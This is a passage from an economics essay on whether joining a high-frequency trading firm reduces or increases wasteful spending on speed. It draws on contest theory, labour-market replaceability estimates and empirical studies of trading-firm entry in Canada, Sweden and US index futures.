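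As Cedar gets better, the incumbents' profit falls, but waste rises at first and then falls. A large drop in incumbents' profit is therefore poor evidence that an entrant has made the race less wasteful. For example, if Cedar's cost is half that of the incumbents, they lose 84% of their profit and waste still goes up.

To find where waste starts to fall, write c for Cedar's cost. Adding up the three firms' spending gives

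waste = 2 − 4(2 + c²)/(2 + c)².

Setting this equal to the original 0.50 gives 5c² − 12c + 4 = 0, whose solutions are c = 0.4 and c = 2. At c = 2, Cedar is so inefficient that it stays out. For values of c between these, its entry increases waste. Cedar's entry reduces waste only if it is more than two and a half times as efficient as Ash and Birch, in which case it wins more than two-thirds of the time.

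The more incumbents there are, the smaller the cost advantage an entrant needs to reduce total spending. With N equal incumbents whose cost is 1, the entrant's cost must be below N(N − 1)/(N² + 1), which is 0.6 for three incumbents and about 0.81 for six. Six firms already waste 83% of the prize, so a seventh with a slightly lower cost can save more by discouraging them from spending.

Ash and Birch never give up completely in these examples, however good Cedar is, because a small effort costs little and sometimes wins. They give up if they also have fixed costs. At a fixed cost of 0.1, neither could justify replacing its equipment to compete with a firm whose cost is 0.2, because even one of them alone against Cedar would make just 0.03 before the fixed cost. Cedar could then be the only competitor and need almost no effort, provided it could speed up again as soon as a rival appeared. That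 is the best case for cheaper winning, but it probably doesn't fit latency arbitrage perfectly, since market makers will keep buying speed to protect their quotes as long as anyone is trying to trade against them.

A more general weakness is that rivals can copy a cheaper method. If a second firm also gets its cost down to 0.2, the two drive out the firms whose cost is 1. Waste returns to 0.50, its level before anyone had the new method, but total effort has risen from 0.50 to 2.5. A third firm with the method raises waste to 0.67. Cornes and Hartley prove a general version of this. One contestant with a fifth of everyone else's costs can hold waste to about 36% of the prize, however many ordinary rivals it has. But with many contestants whose costs are as low as the leader's, nearly all of the prize is wasted.

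The higher effort could also be a problem in itself. The low-cost entrant in the table reduces spending but makes the race faster. If the extra speed mainly hurts slow traders, the entrant could increase the harm to outsiders even while reducing waste.

The trader at the bank would be joining an existing firm, so the relevant comparisons are among the table's rows after the first. In this model, she reduces waste by joining the leader and increases it by helping a weaker firm catch up. If she lowers the leader's cost from 0.5 to 0.4, waste falls from 0.56 to 0.50. If she helps a laggard with a cost of 1.5 draw level, waste rises from 0.61 to 0.67. If she joins one of three equal firms and lowers its cost from 1 to 0.8, waste falls slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65.

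### What a low cost leaves out

A firm's costs are what it pays, which may be less than what society gives up. If Cedar's costs are low because it has a better design for a microwave link, society saves as well. But if its engineers are paid less than they could contribute elsewhere, society saves less than Cedar does.

In the example where Cedar's cost is 0.2, Ash and Birch spend 0.17 between them and Cedar spends 0.15. For total waste to stay below the original 0.50, Cedar's effort must cost society less than 0.33. So the saving disappears if the resources Cedar uses are worth more than 2.25 times what it pays for them. An engineer's work could easily be worth more than 2.25 times her pay if she would otherwise have done medical research that helped millions of people who never paid her.

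But the same test applies to the incumbents. If their engineers would also have done valuable research, discouraging Ash and Birch releases people whose work is worth more than their salaries. If everyone's true cost is three times the private cost, the comparison doesn't change. The hidden cost matters when the entrant's staff have unusually good alternatives. That seems quite likely for someone who joins to do good, because she might accept a lower salary and would probably have done something useful otherwise.

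In Corchón's model, people can either compete for a prize worth V or do productive work that earns them ρ. In the lottery contest, each of n equal competitors makes V/n², so people keep entering until n is about √(V/ρ). If the prize is worth 100 times what a person could earn productively, ten people compete for it. If productive earnings then fall by three-quarters, the number rises to 20. People compare the contest with what productive work pays them, so too many will choose the contest if their work would have been worth more to others than it paid.

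People may also misjudge how good they are. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that when contestants overestimate what their effort achieves, more of them always enter, and total spending can exceed the value of the prize. If Cedar joins because it believes its cost is 0.3, but its cost is really 1, its entry will raise waste by a third instead of reducing it.

### When the fastest firm always wins

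Unlike a lottery, a single race between trading firms involves little luck. In about 96% of the London races, the winner's message had also reached the exchange first. Economists model such contests as an *all-pay auction*, in which every bidder pays its bid and the highest bidder gets the prize.

The all-pay auction has no equilibrium in which each firm settles on one level of effort. If Ash always spent 0.5, Birch could win by spending 0.51, and Ash would then want to spend 0.52. Once the bids were too high to be worth making, one firm would drop out. The other could then cut its spending almost to zero, and the first would come back in. In equilibrium, the firms therefore vary their effort unpredictably. Trading firms presumably don't choose their spending at random, but they may well be unable to predict each other's next upgrade.

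The effect of a strong entrant can be surprising. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, consider a politician who wants to collect as much as possible from lobbyists. They show that the politician may do best to exclude the lobbyists who value the favour most, a result known as the *exclusion principle*. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, explain that a bidder who is far stronger than the rest can weaken the rivalry among them. If the highest value that any bidder places on the prize is v₁ and the next highest is v₂, expected total spending is

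(v₁ + v₂)v₂/2v₁.

Suppose two incumbents value the prize at 1 and 0.9. The stronger one is equally likely to spend any amount between zero and 0.9, so it spends 0.45 on average. The weaker one spends nothing 10% of the time and otherwise does the same as the stronger one, so it spends 0.405 on average, and the two together spend an average of 0.855.

Now a third contestant joins who values the prize at 3. It never needs to spend more than 1, because neither incumbent would go above that, and it spends 0.50 on average. The incumbent who values the prize at 1 stays out of two-thirds of the contests and spends 0.17 on average. The other incumbent spends nothing. Total spending falls to 0.667. It falls only if the third contestant values the prize at more than about 1.41. At a value of 1.2, for example, the third contestant would raise total spending to 0.92.

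A firm may be stronger because it values the prize more or because effort costs it less. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, show that the two have the same effect on behaviour. A contestant who values the prize at 3 makes the same efforts as one who values it at 1 and has a third of the costs, but the second wastes only a third as many resources. Firms racing for trading profits compete for the same money, so differences in cost usually matter more.

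In that case, the firm with the lowest cost, c₁, can always win by making slightly more effort than the firm with the next lowest cost, c₂, could make without a loss. This uses up c₁/c₂ of the prize and leaves 1 − c₁/c₂ as profit. In equilibrium, the lowest-cost firm makes exactly that profit on average and the others make nothing, so the remaining c₁/c₂ of the prize is wasted. Two equal incumbents waste the whole prize. If Cedar enters at 80% of their cost, waste falls to 80% of the prize, and if it enters at 20%, waste falls to 20%.

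The case for joining is thus much stronger in the all-pay auction than in the lottery. Any entrant with lower costs than two equal incumbents reduces waste, whereas in the lottery its costs must be below 40% of theirs. Effort also falls in the all-pay auction, while it rises in the lottery. But the draining version of the case is weaker in the all-pay auction, because two equal incumbents already make no profit on average, so an entrant has no profit to take from them.

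Spending can still be very high in some years. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries find in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that two equal contestants together spend more than the prize is worth half of the time, although their average total spending never exceeds the prize's value.

The exclusion principle also depends heavily on the highest effort being certain to win. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that it does not apply to the lottery. For the same three contestants, the formula for unequal values in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives total spending of 0.47 with only the two incumbents and 0.82 once the contestant who values the prize at 3 joins. This matters for an entrant that plans to give its winnings away and so values them more than its rivals do. It will compete harder for the prize,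 which in a lottery only adds to total spending.

The rules of the contest can also remove the saving. Gale and Stegeman propose a scheme in which the strongest bidder must beat the others by a margin announced in advance. With bidders who value the prize at 3 and 1, the right margin raises total spending from 0.67 to nearly 2.67, and the organiser never wants to exclude the strongest bidder. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* similarly finds that exclusion becomes unnecessary if the organiser can favour some contestants over others. A politician who keeps the bids has a reason to keep a contest close, as would an exchange that made its money by selling speed.

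Latency arbitrage probably lies somewhere between the lottery and the all-pay auction. The fastest message nearly always wins a given race, but firms use the same equipment in thousands of races, and no single firm wins them all. Both models are special cases of a contest in which the chance of winning is proportional to effort raised to some power. A power of 1 gives the lottery, and as the power grows without limit the contest becomes an all-pay auction. With a power below 1, effort matters less than in the lottery, and Corchón shows that equal firms waste proportionally less. Three firms with a power of one half, for example, waste a third of the prize instead of two-thirds. We can't tell which power is right from the £60 million a year that Aquilina and colleagues estimate for British shares, because that is what firms won before paying for their speed. Real people also may not spend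 what these equilibria predict, and *What happened when new competitors entered* covers how they behave in laboratory contests.

### Entry in ordinary markets

Firms take business from rivals in ordinary markets as well as in contests. If a town has three bakeries and a fourth opens, most of the new bakery's customers will probably come from the other three. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this *business stealing* and show that it can attract too many firms even to a market for something useful. The new baker counts all the profit on the bread it sells, but to work out the benefit to society, we must subtract the value of the bread that the other bakers no longer sell.

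In one of their examples, firms sell identical products and each must pay a set-up cost. Seven firms enter when three would be best for society, and 26 enter when eight would be best. The resulting loss is fairly modest, at 7.8% of the total gain that the market could produce in the first case and 3.8% in the second. The extra firms add set-up costs, but they also push down prices, which benefits customers.

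Mankiw and Whinston's closest example to a trading race is a cartel whose firms agree to keep total output at the monopoly level, however many of them there are. A new firm then adds no output and doesn't lower the price. It only pays another set-up cost and takes a share of the existing profit. Firms keep entering until set-up costs use up all the profit, and if each set-up cost is small, society loses half of what the market could have produced.

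Cheaper entry reduces the loss in the ordinary market but not in the cartel. As set-up costs shrink, more firms enter the ordinary market, competition drives the price down towards cost, and the loss disappears. In the cartel, profit still attracts entrants, so many firms with low set-up costs together waste as much as a few firms with high ones. Cornes and Hartley get the same result for contests. Making it easier to start a trading firm would therefore not, by itself, reduce the total that firms spend competing for a fixed prize.

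A new firm can also offer something different. A fourth bakery might be the only one that makes rye bread, and some customers would value it at more than its price. Mankiw and Whinston show that the benefit of variety can outweigh business stealing, in which case too few firms enter. If Headlands Tech is right that trading firms occupy many niches, a new one might help investors by quoting prices in shares that the others neglect. A new firm that chases the same out-of-date quotes as everyone else adds no variety.

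One needs data to tell which effect is larger in a real market. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* estimates how listening and advertising revenue change with the number of stations in 135 American metropolitan areas. If an extra station mostly draws listeners from other stations, it adds little benefit to offset its costs. For trading firms, the corresponding evidence would be whether investors pay less or trade more after a new firm arrives.

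## Whom a new worker displaces

If the trader at the bank takes the job, the high-frequency firm gains an engineer, but the industry may not, because the engineer who would otherwise have been hired may now work outside the industry. *Replaceability* is the extent to which other people would have done the same work without her. *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) expresses it as the difference a worker really makes divided by the difference she appears to make. If a surgeon appears to save 100 lives, but other surgeons would have saved 90 of those patients, the ratio is 0.1.

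Paul Christiano, whose analysis 80,000 Hours draws on, starts with two answers to how much the trader's work adds to the race, then improves on them. One answer counts all her work, ignoring the candidate the firm would otherwise have hired. The other counts none of it because the firm would have hired that candidate, but this overlooks that trading firms now have one more person to choose from, which makes engineers slightly cheaper to hire.

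### How many jobs one more worker adds

When engineers' pay falls, firms hire a few more of them, and a few people who would have worked in trading choose something else. How many jobs a newcomer adds depends on which response is stronger.

Suppose pay falls by 1%. Write e_d for the percentage by which the number of engineers that firms want rises, and e_s for the percentage by which the number of people willing to work in the industry falls. These are the elasticities of labour demand and supply, both as positive numbers. One more willing worker then adds

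e_d/(e_s + e_d)

jobs and displaces e_s/(e_s + e_d) of another worker.

In an industry with 1,000 engineers where the elasticities of labor supply and demand are both 1, 20 newcomers would lower pay by 1%. Firms would create ten jobs and ten of the original engineers would leave, so each newcomer would add 0.5 of a job. If the supply elasticity were 3 instead, it would take 40 newcomers to lower pay by 1%. Firms would still create ten jobs, but 30 of the original engineers would leave, so each newcomer would add only 0.25 of a job.

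One engineer can't lower pay by 1%, and most firms wouldn't notice her arrival. 80,000 Hours therefore considers the average effect of a newcomer. If 1,000 newcomers would add 500 jobs, each adds half a job on average, even if most of them change nothing and a few cause a firm to hire a whole team.

### Where the displaced worker goes

Christiano then suggests that supply is very elastic in most industries, since people whose pay falls can move to better-paid work elsewhere. If so, the trader's joining would add almost no jobs, and she could ignore her effect on the race and think only about what to do with her salary.

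But the engineer she displaces will take another job. Perhaps he joins a company that makes mapping software, and the person who would have worked there joins a bank, and so on. Nobody can follow this chain to its end, so Christiano compares the whole economy with and without her. If the market puts people roughly where they produce the most, her joining the workforce adds one person's work wherever an extra person is most productive. On this view, it doesn't matter whether she starts at the trading firm or the mapping company.

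Christiano adds two qualifications. People go where the rewards are highest, which may not be where they produce the most. Workers also have different skills, so a new worker increases the supply of whichever skill she uses.

The first qualification matters a lot in a zero-sum industry, where an engineer can earn a high salary by helping her firm take money from rivals. If trading firms pay the most for her skills, she might add to the race even by joining the mapping company, because someone she displaces there could go into trading.

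Christiano's last step allows for people who care about more than pay. Suppose the trader turns down the high-frequency firm for a worse-paid job that she thinks is useful. She may displace somebody who wanted that job for the same reason, and who now goes into trading instead. Her effect is therefore on the mix of motives in the labour force as a whole. One more person who will give up pay for useful work moves the labour force slightly away from doing whatever pays best and towards doing whatever does the most good. The exception is someone with such unusual values that nobody else would have considered the job, since she displaces no one.

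Someone who goes into trading to give away her salary chooses her job the same way as someone who cares only about money. Her donations change what people pay for, but her choice of job doesn't change what people are willing to work for. Christiano suggests comparing these two effects when choosing between useful work and donating. He isn't sure the later steps of his argument are right, and they depend on labour markets working fairly well.

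### Estimates for different jobs

Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, writing for 80,000 Hours, estimated how many jobs one more worker adds in different kinds of work.

| Kind of job | Jobs added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with a quota, such as training posts for British barristers | About 0 | Someone else would have had the place |
| Jobs with transferable skills, such as banking and consultancy | Less than 0.5 | People can easily move to other industries |
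| Jobs that people strongly prefer, such as charity work | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Few people leave when pay falls |
| Very specialised jobs that employers struggle to fill | Close to 1 | The job might otherwise have stayed empty |

Trading seems closest to banking, although the most specialised trading jobs may belong in the last row.

These figures come from reasoning about how easily people can move, with very little data to support them. Economists can measure how firms respond to a larger supply of workers only when an event changes the supply and nothing else, which is rare. The few studies that O'Keeffe-O'Donovan found for particular occupations mostly concern single employers. One estimated the elasticity of the supply of teachers to a Norwegian school at 1.4. For nurses at a single hospital, one study estimated between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one estimated 0.1. If the elasticity of demand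 were 1, an extra nurse would add about 0.2 of a job with a supply elasticity of 3.8, and about 0.9 with one of 0.1. Even an exact figure for one hospital would be a poor guide to nursing as a whole, because nurses can change hospitals without leaving the occupation.

Ellul, Pagano and Scognamiglio (2026) provide better evidence on how people choose between finance and other work. In *Careers in Finance*, they followed 11,255 American professionals and compared the industries people entered with the risk-adjusted earnings that careers in each industry went on to provide. When these earnings improved by one standard deviation in asset management and investment banking relative to services, the chance that a new worker started in asset management or investment banking rose by 2.8 percentage points, about 11% of its average. The chance of starting in high-tech fell by one point, about 10% of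 its average. When they analyzed people with and without a master's degree or PhD separately, the shift away from high-tech was significant only among those with one.

High-frequency firms presumably want many of the same people, so this is some support for putting trading in the "less than 0.5" row. It doesn't give a value for e_s, because the result is per standard deviation of career earnings, not per 1% change in pay. Ellul and colleagues also found that 75% of people were still where they started 20 years later, whether in finance or outside it. A new trader is therefore more likely to displace a graduate who never enters trading than a colleague who leaves it. Starting pay alone didn't predict what people chose, so the displacement may take years, as graduates revise what they expect to earn over a whole career.

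### Firms that hire everyone good enough

Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, objects that some firms have no fixed number of jobs to fill. His example is Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people who want to earn money to donate. Kuhn says it hires as many qualified people as it can find, so someone who joins doesn't take a job from anyone else. In the formula, this *threshold hiring* makes the demand for able people infinitely elastic, so each recruit adds a whole job.

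Kuhn gives two reasons why such a firm might not raise its pay until it has all the people it wants, even though an economist might expect it to. People with the right technical skills may be too scarce for higher pay to attract many more, and a very profitable firm can afford to hire in a less than rational way. He describes his evidence as highly anecdotal.

A commenter named Paul asks in reply how the firm chose its threshold. Presumably it wants anyone who will bring in more than they cost. But traders at different firms compete for the same opportunities, so each one brings in less as more people join the industry. Suppose every firm requires a recruit to bring in $1 million a year. After 100 able people have joined various firms, an applicant who would have brought in $1.02 million might bring in only $0.98 million, and even a firm that hired none of the 100 turns him down. Applicants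 now need more ability to be hired, although nobody at Jane Street has had to choose between him and another recruit. Paul concludes that threshold hiring is how supply and demand would look from inside a firm.

The reply seems right over the long run, especially for a race over a fixed prize, but it may take a while to apply. As Todd told Koehler and colleagues, a fast-growing organisation can spend years hiring everyone above its threshold before it reaches the size it wants. Many people leave a job within that time, so a recruit could add nearly a whole worker for as long as she stays. But in Todd's example, the organisation can't grow faster because its managers are short of time, so she might still delay somebody else's arrival because they have to train her first.

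Todd also commented on Kuhn's post. He estimated that one more worker in an ordinary labour market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs, and said that 80,000 Hours had never told people that their direct effect was zero. He later took some of this back in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He wrote that the organisation had sometimes suggested in its early days that the direct effect of taking a job was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful work. He apologised, mainly because he thought the idea might have put people off valuable jobs.

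The post argues that replaceability makes a worker's real effect smaller than it appears, but that nobody knows by how much. Even if the real effect is half the apparent one, someone in a very harmful job still does a lot of harm. In 2020, Todd guessed that supply and demand halve a worker's effect on average, and advised people not to rely heavily on such estimates when choosing a career.

### Hiring and pay at trading firms

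Trading firms have recently hired more people and paid them much more. Jump Trading's British staff grew from 300 to 336 in 2025, while their average pay rose by 55% to $1.07 million (McMurray 2026, *Jump Trading joined the $1m per head club in London*). Jane Street's British staff grew by over 100 to 790, and its spending on pay there almost doubled (McMurray 2026, *Jane Street's UK pay*).

Dividing the growth in staff by the growth in pay is an unreliable way to estimate the elasticity of supply, because pay at firms like Jump and Quadrature probably depends more on the year's profits than on what it takes to attract another engineer. For Jump this method gives about 0.2, which would mean that a newcomer displaces hardly anyone. For Quadrature, a London firm, it gives a negative number. McMurray reports in *Quiet London quant firm Quadrature paid its staff £4.5m per head* that the firm's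 staff fell from 173 to 169 while their average pay rose from £2.78 million to £4.55 million.

*Compensating Financial Experts* gives another reason to be careful with averages. In its model, average pay in finance can rise when more people enter, even though pay in each job falls. This happens when a larger share of workers become traders, who earn more than the people who create investments.

Quadrature's turnover grew by almost £1 billion in the year its staff shrank, so it doesn't expand whenever it can afford to. Jane Street's growth fits Kuhn's description better, but any firm might grow in a very profitable year. Jane Street's *What to expect* says that the firm tries to interview as many people as it can and considers each of them for every open role, which could be true whether or not the number of roles is fixed. It also says that many of the firm's staff failed the interviews the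 first time, so an applicant whom the trader displaces this year might be hired next year.

The most able applicants also have good alternatives, which should make the supply of workers more elastic. According to McMurray's *OpenAI outpaid quant trading firms in London last year*, OpenAI's British company doubled its staff and paid an average of £2.3 million in 2025, including shares. That was more than Jane Street paid in London.

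Counting workers leaves out much of what firms spend. McMurray (2026) reports in *Hudson River Trading paid £820k per head to its UK staff* that the firm also spent £2.4 million per head on equipment, nearly three times as much as on pay. Some of the equipment is probably for research rather than speed. But if each engineer needs a lot of it, someone whose joining adds half a worker to the industry may add considerably more than half a salary to its costs.

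### Visa lotteries

US visa lotteries are the closest thing to an experiment on what one worker adds. American employers need an H-1B visa to hire a foreign graduate for many specialised jobs. In some years they applied for more visas than the law allowed, so the government chose among the applications at random. Comparing the firms that won with those that lost should therefore show how much difference the extra worker made.

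Two studies of these lotteries disagree. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) finds that a firm that won one more visa employed about 1.5 fewer other workers. If the visa brought in one person, the firm ended up with about half a worker fewer in total, which is impossible under the formula. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) finds that each win left a firm with 0.83 more workers in total.

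The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on U.S. Labor Markets* (2025) compares two studies of H-1B visa lotteries. Doran and colleagues studied about 2,750 employers, most of which had already obtained other H-1B visas that year, and assumed that each win meant one more visa worker. Mahajan and colleagues studied about 20,000 employers in a later lottery. They inferred from other paperwork which firms had lost, but got similar results from the 2020 lotteries, for which they had complete records.

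The 0.83 figure is too high for the trader's purposes, because more than half of it is workers without degrees, whom firms apparently hired to work alongside the graduates. Each win added only about 0.3 foreign graduates and 0.1 American ones, or roughly 0.4 of a graduate per visa, which is well inside Todd's range. But this isn't a clean measure of replaceability, because while some losing firms may have found other foreign graduates, some of the winners' recruits may never have come.

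Each win added one worker at firms with fewer than ten employees but had much smaller effects at larger firms. Mahajan and colleagues think small firms may find it harder to replace a lost recruit. By that reasoning, the trader would affect a tiny trading firm's size more than a big one's.

Neither lottery study shows what happened to the industry as a whole. If a firm that loses the lottery fills its vacancy by hiring from a rival, the industry is still one worker short. Most of the employers were also outside finance, many of them in technology.

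### An unusually able recruit

So far we have assumed that the newcomer is about as good at the job as the people she displaces. But Todd thinks the best candidate for a job may well achieve twice as much as the marginal one, even when hundreds have applied.

Suppose the trader can do the work of two ordinary engineers. If firms have a fixed number of desks and she displaces half an ordinary engineer, she adds one and a half engineers' work to the industry. If firms instead hire until no profitable work is left, she uses up twice as much of that work as an ordinary recruit, so she displaces a whole engineer and adds the work of one. If supply is three times as elastic as demand, she adds 1.25 engineers' work in the first case and 0.5 in the second. An ordinary recruit would add less in each case, 0.5 when a recruit displaces half an engineer and 0.25 when supply is three times as elastic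 as demand.

The case for joining in order to drain money from rivals is strongest for someone who is much better than the other candidates, because she takes the most from them. But she is also the hardest to replace, so she adds the most effort to the competition.

The formula also assumes that rival firms want as many engineers at any level of pay as they did before she joined. That is reasonable for bakers, but trading firms may well respond to each other's hiring. If her firm's rivals hire more engineers to catch up, she could add more than one worker to the industry, which is the outcome she feared. If they give up competing, she could add less than the formula predicts or even shrink the industry. Both responses could happen at once, as in the lottery model.

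If rivals' demand doesn't change much, a reasonable guess is that an ordinary recruit adds a quarter to a half of one worker's effort to a trading race. An outstanding recruit could easily add a whole worker's effort or more.

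## What happened when new competitors entered

In theory, a new trading firm takes business from existing firms, which may respond by spending more on speed, spending less, or offering investors better prices. Exchange records show when a firm first traded a particular share, how its rivals behaved afterwards and sometimes what each firm earned. Researchers can use these records to study whether an entrant hurts its rivals or helps investors. But the records don't show what firms spent on speed, so researchers can't tell from them whether an entrant makes the race for speed more wasteful.

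### Eleven firms enter a Canadian exchange

Alpha, a Canadian stock exchange, opened in November 2008 and had no high-frequency firms for its first five months. Eleven arrived over the next few years. *High-Frequency Trading Competition* (Brogaard and Garriott, 2019) tracked their trading in 279 stocks. A firm could start trading different stocks on different days, so the eleven firms produced 1,121 separate entries.

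Brogaard and Garriott compared each share that a new high-frequency firm entered with a similar share on Alpha that no such firm entered around the same time. They compared the month before entry with the three months after it, and included only shares that at least one high-frequency firm already traded. Firms preferred heavily traded shares, but recent market conditions explained only about 4% of the variation in when they entered, so it is unlikely that they simply entered when spreads were about to narrow anyway.

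*Passive* entrants mostly posted offers, as market makers do. *Aggressive* entrants mostly traded against offers others had posted. The table shows the changes in the first month.

| New firm in the share | Share of trading by all high-frequency firms | Share of trading by incumbent high-frequency firms | Spread paid by other traders (passive entrants only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Up 4.9 points | Down 5.1 points | Down 0.38% of the price |
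| Third | Up 3.3 points | Down 0.9 points | Down 0.04% of the price |
| Fourth or later | Up 2.4 points | Down 0.4 points | No clear change |

An investor who bought $10,000 of shares and later sold them would have saved about $38 after the second firm arrived and another $4 after the third. The incumbents narrowed their own spreads by almost as much. Aggressive entrants had little effect on spreads, with no clear change in six of the nine comparisons and a small improvement in the other three.

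Budish, Cramton and Shim's model assumes that market makers have already competed the spread down to their costs, so it gives no reason to expect extra firms to narrow it. Brogaard and Garriott think the firms behave more like bakers who each decide how many loaves to bake. When another baker opens, the town eats more bread, the price falls and the existing bakers sell less.

In the simplest version of the bakery model, a firm that joins a single incumbent takes half of its sales from that incumbent. The second firm on Alpha matched this almost exactly, taking half of its share of about 10 points from incumbents. But the model predicts that a third firm will take two-thirds of its sales from incumbents and a fourth will take three-quarters. On Alpha, the third firm took about 22% of its share from incumbents, and later firms took about 15%. Brogaard and Garriott also had no data on costs,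 so they couldn't rule out that each new firm was more efficient than the last.

Late entrants look much more like business stealers in an earlier version of the study. In *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, Brogaard, Garriott and Pomeranets (2014) looked at about 100 of the largest shares and counted only entrants that did at least 2% of the trading. They found 17 firms and 240 entries. Firms kept entering even though, from the third firm onwards, entrants took their business from incumbents and added nothing measurable to high-frequency firms' combined share of trading.

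The difference probably arises because the later version includes many tiny entrants. In shares that already had six or more high-frequency firms, the average newcomer did only 1.5% of the trading, too little to take much business from anyone. A late entrant that trades on a large scale probably displaces incumbents.

The effect on spreads is also much smaller in the earlier version. When a passive firm entered, the incumbents' best spread narrowed by 0.008% of the price, from an average of about 0.045%. This is probably the Canadian figure that Mala cites. The earlier version left out shares with very wide spreads, while the later one included shares that hardly anyone had been making a market in. Even after a third firm arrived, spreads on Alpha averaged about 1.75%, compared with 1% for the same shares on the Toronto Stock Exchange. Investors who could trade there already had a better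 price, so they gained less than the table suggests.

Only the earlier version estimates revenue. Incumbents earned an estimated $27 less per $10,000 traded after a competitor entered, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. It is also implausibly large, because a spread of 0.045% is worth only $4.50 on $10,000 of shares. The direction matches contest theory, but the average incumbent kept making money.

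The entrants seem to have earned less than the incumbents. Brogaard and colleagues suggest that the entrants may have been learning, supporting another part of their business, or accepting losses to push the incumbents out. The last would be Elm's strategy of staying until somebody else gives up, but the data can't distinguish it from inexperience.

### A second firm in Sweden

Breckenfelder (2019), in *Competition among High-Frequency Traders, and Market Quality*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He studied the shares of Sweden's 30 largest listed companies between June 2009 and January 2010, when big international high-frequency firms had just arrived. He compared days when one of these firms was trading a share with days when two or more were. Firms often started or stopped trading a share, so he had 228 changes between one firm and several, in either direction, to study. The average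 comparison covered about four days.

When firms competed, the spread widened by 5%, or about 0.01% of the price. A given amount of net buying moved the price 23% further, and prices swung 9% to 14% more within the day. Other traders' orders became harder to fill. The effects reversed when all but one firm left.

Breckenfelder blames speculative trading, which rose from 29% to 41% of high-frequency firms' trading. He counted a purchase as speculative if the price had risen over the previous five minutes and fell over the next five, and a sale as speculative if the price had fallen and then rose. Such a trade pushes the price further in a direction that turns out to be wrong.

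Breckenfelder seems to have found firms chasing the same short-lived price movements, which is different from latency arbitrage. Competing firms were on the same side of the market in about 70% of five-minute periods. A latency arbitrage trade wouldn't normally count as speculative. When Ash buys an out-of-date offer at $100.02, the price moves to $100.10 and there is no particular reason for it to fall back.

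A firm might also start trading a share because it expects an unusually volatile day, in which case the volatility would have caused the competition. Breckenfelder found nothing unusual in the days before an entry, but that doesn't rule out firms reacting to news the same morning. He therefore used a rule change as a second test.

In October 2009, the Stockholm exchange reduced the *tick size*, the smallest amount by which a price can change, for many shares. In one group, the tick became smaller relative to the price than it had been for any share before, and more high-frequency firms began trading those shares. In a second group, the tick shrank but stayed within the old range. High-frequency trading in those shares roughly doubled, but the number of competing firms didn't change. A third group kept its old tick size.

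In stocks where the tick shrank without attracting new competitors, price impact fell by about 17% and volatility within the day by about 20%. Where new competitors arrived, price impact was about 21% higher than it would otherwise have been, and volatility about 15% higher. Competition therefore cancelled out the improvement in price impact, but volatility still ended up lower than before the reform. The speculative share of trading rose by four percentage points in this test, compared with 12 in the first. The stocks that attracted new firms also ended up with the smallest ticks, which may have affected trading directly.

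Breckenfelder concludes that regulators might want to encourage high-frequency trading but discourage competition between the firms that do it. His results cover how the firms traded, so we can't use them to determine whether the first high-frequency firm trading a share lost revenue when a second arrived.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies compare one high-frequency firm with two, so the number of competitors doesn't explain why their results disagree. But the markets were very different. Alpha was a new exchange where spreads were often far wider than in Toronto, so a second market maker could easily narrow them. Spreads on Sweden's largest shares were already roughly 0.1% to 0.2%, which left much less room to narrow them.

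Another difference is that Brogaard and Garriott studied firms that kept trading a share for at least three months, whereas many of Breckenfelder's changes lasted only days. A firm that intends to stay has reason to compete for regular business, but one that comes for a few days may be responding to a burst of trading.

Breckenfelder criticises the Canadian data because Brogaard and Garriott had to infer from trading patterns which accounts belonged to high-frequency firms, whereas he could see the firms' names. He also objects that Alpha was growing and installing faster computers at the time. Comparing Alpha shares with each other should remove some of that effect. His most serious objection is that Alpha handled only 7% to 18% of the trading in these shares, so a firm that "entered" a share on Alpha might have been trading it in Toronto for years. If so, the Canadian study shows what happens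 when a firm expands to another exchange, which isn't quite the same as a new competitor joining the industry.

Both results could easily be right. A second or third market maker probably helps investors on a new exchange with little trading, while a second fast firm in a busy share may do some harm. Latency arbitrage is most common in busy shares on established exchanges, so Sweden is the closer comparison for the trader at the bank. But she is worried about spending on speed, which neither study measured. The damage Breckenfelder found also doesn't seem to come mainly from the kind of trading she would be helping with.

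### Who earns the money in index futures

Traders also race each other in the futures contract whose price jumped in Chicago in the example of Ash and Birch. That contract is the E-mini, the main futures contract on the S&P 500, and trading in it is zero-sum before costs. *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014) uses records of E-mini trades from August 2010 to August 2012. It counts each trading account as a firm and identifies 85 high-frequency firms, which did a little over half of the trading.

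The average aggressive firm made $74,000 a day, while the average passive firm made $12,600. Over the minute after each trade, aggressive firms made about 45% of their profits from other high-frequency firms and the rest from everyone else. An aggressive entrant would thus take a lot of money from rivals, as the draining argument requires, but slightly more from outsiders. Each outsider loses very little. In August 2010, high-frequency firms cost other traders about $1.10 per $50,000 contract.

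An entrant that wanted to avoid trading against other people's quotes could act as a market maker instead. Judging by these averages, it would earn about a sixth as much and so have less to give away.

A few firms earned most of the money. Baron and his co-authors measured this with the *Herfindahl index*, which adds up the squares of each firm's share of the total. Two equal firms give an index of 0.5, and ten equal firms give 0.1. The index for aggressive firms' profits was 0.36 in 2010 and showed no clear trend, while the index for passive firms' profits rose from 0.29 to 0.55.

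These figures probably exaggerate the concentration, because they are averages of daily indices and a few firms will be lucky on any given day. But passive firms' trading volume also became more concentrated. Its index rose from 0.13 to 0.33, roughly equivalent to going from eight equal firms to three. Firms that did well in one month also tended to do well in the next, which luck wouldn't explain.

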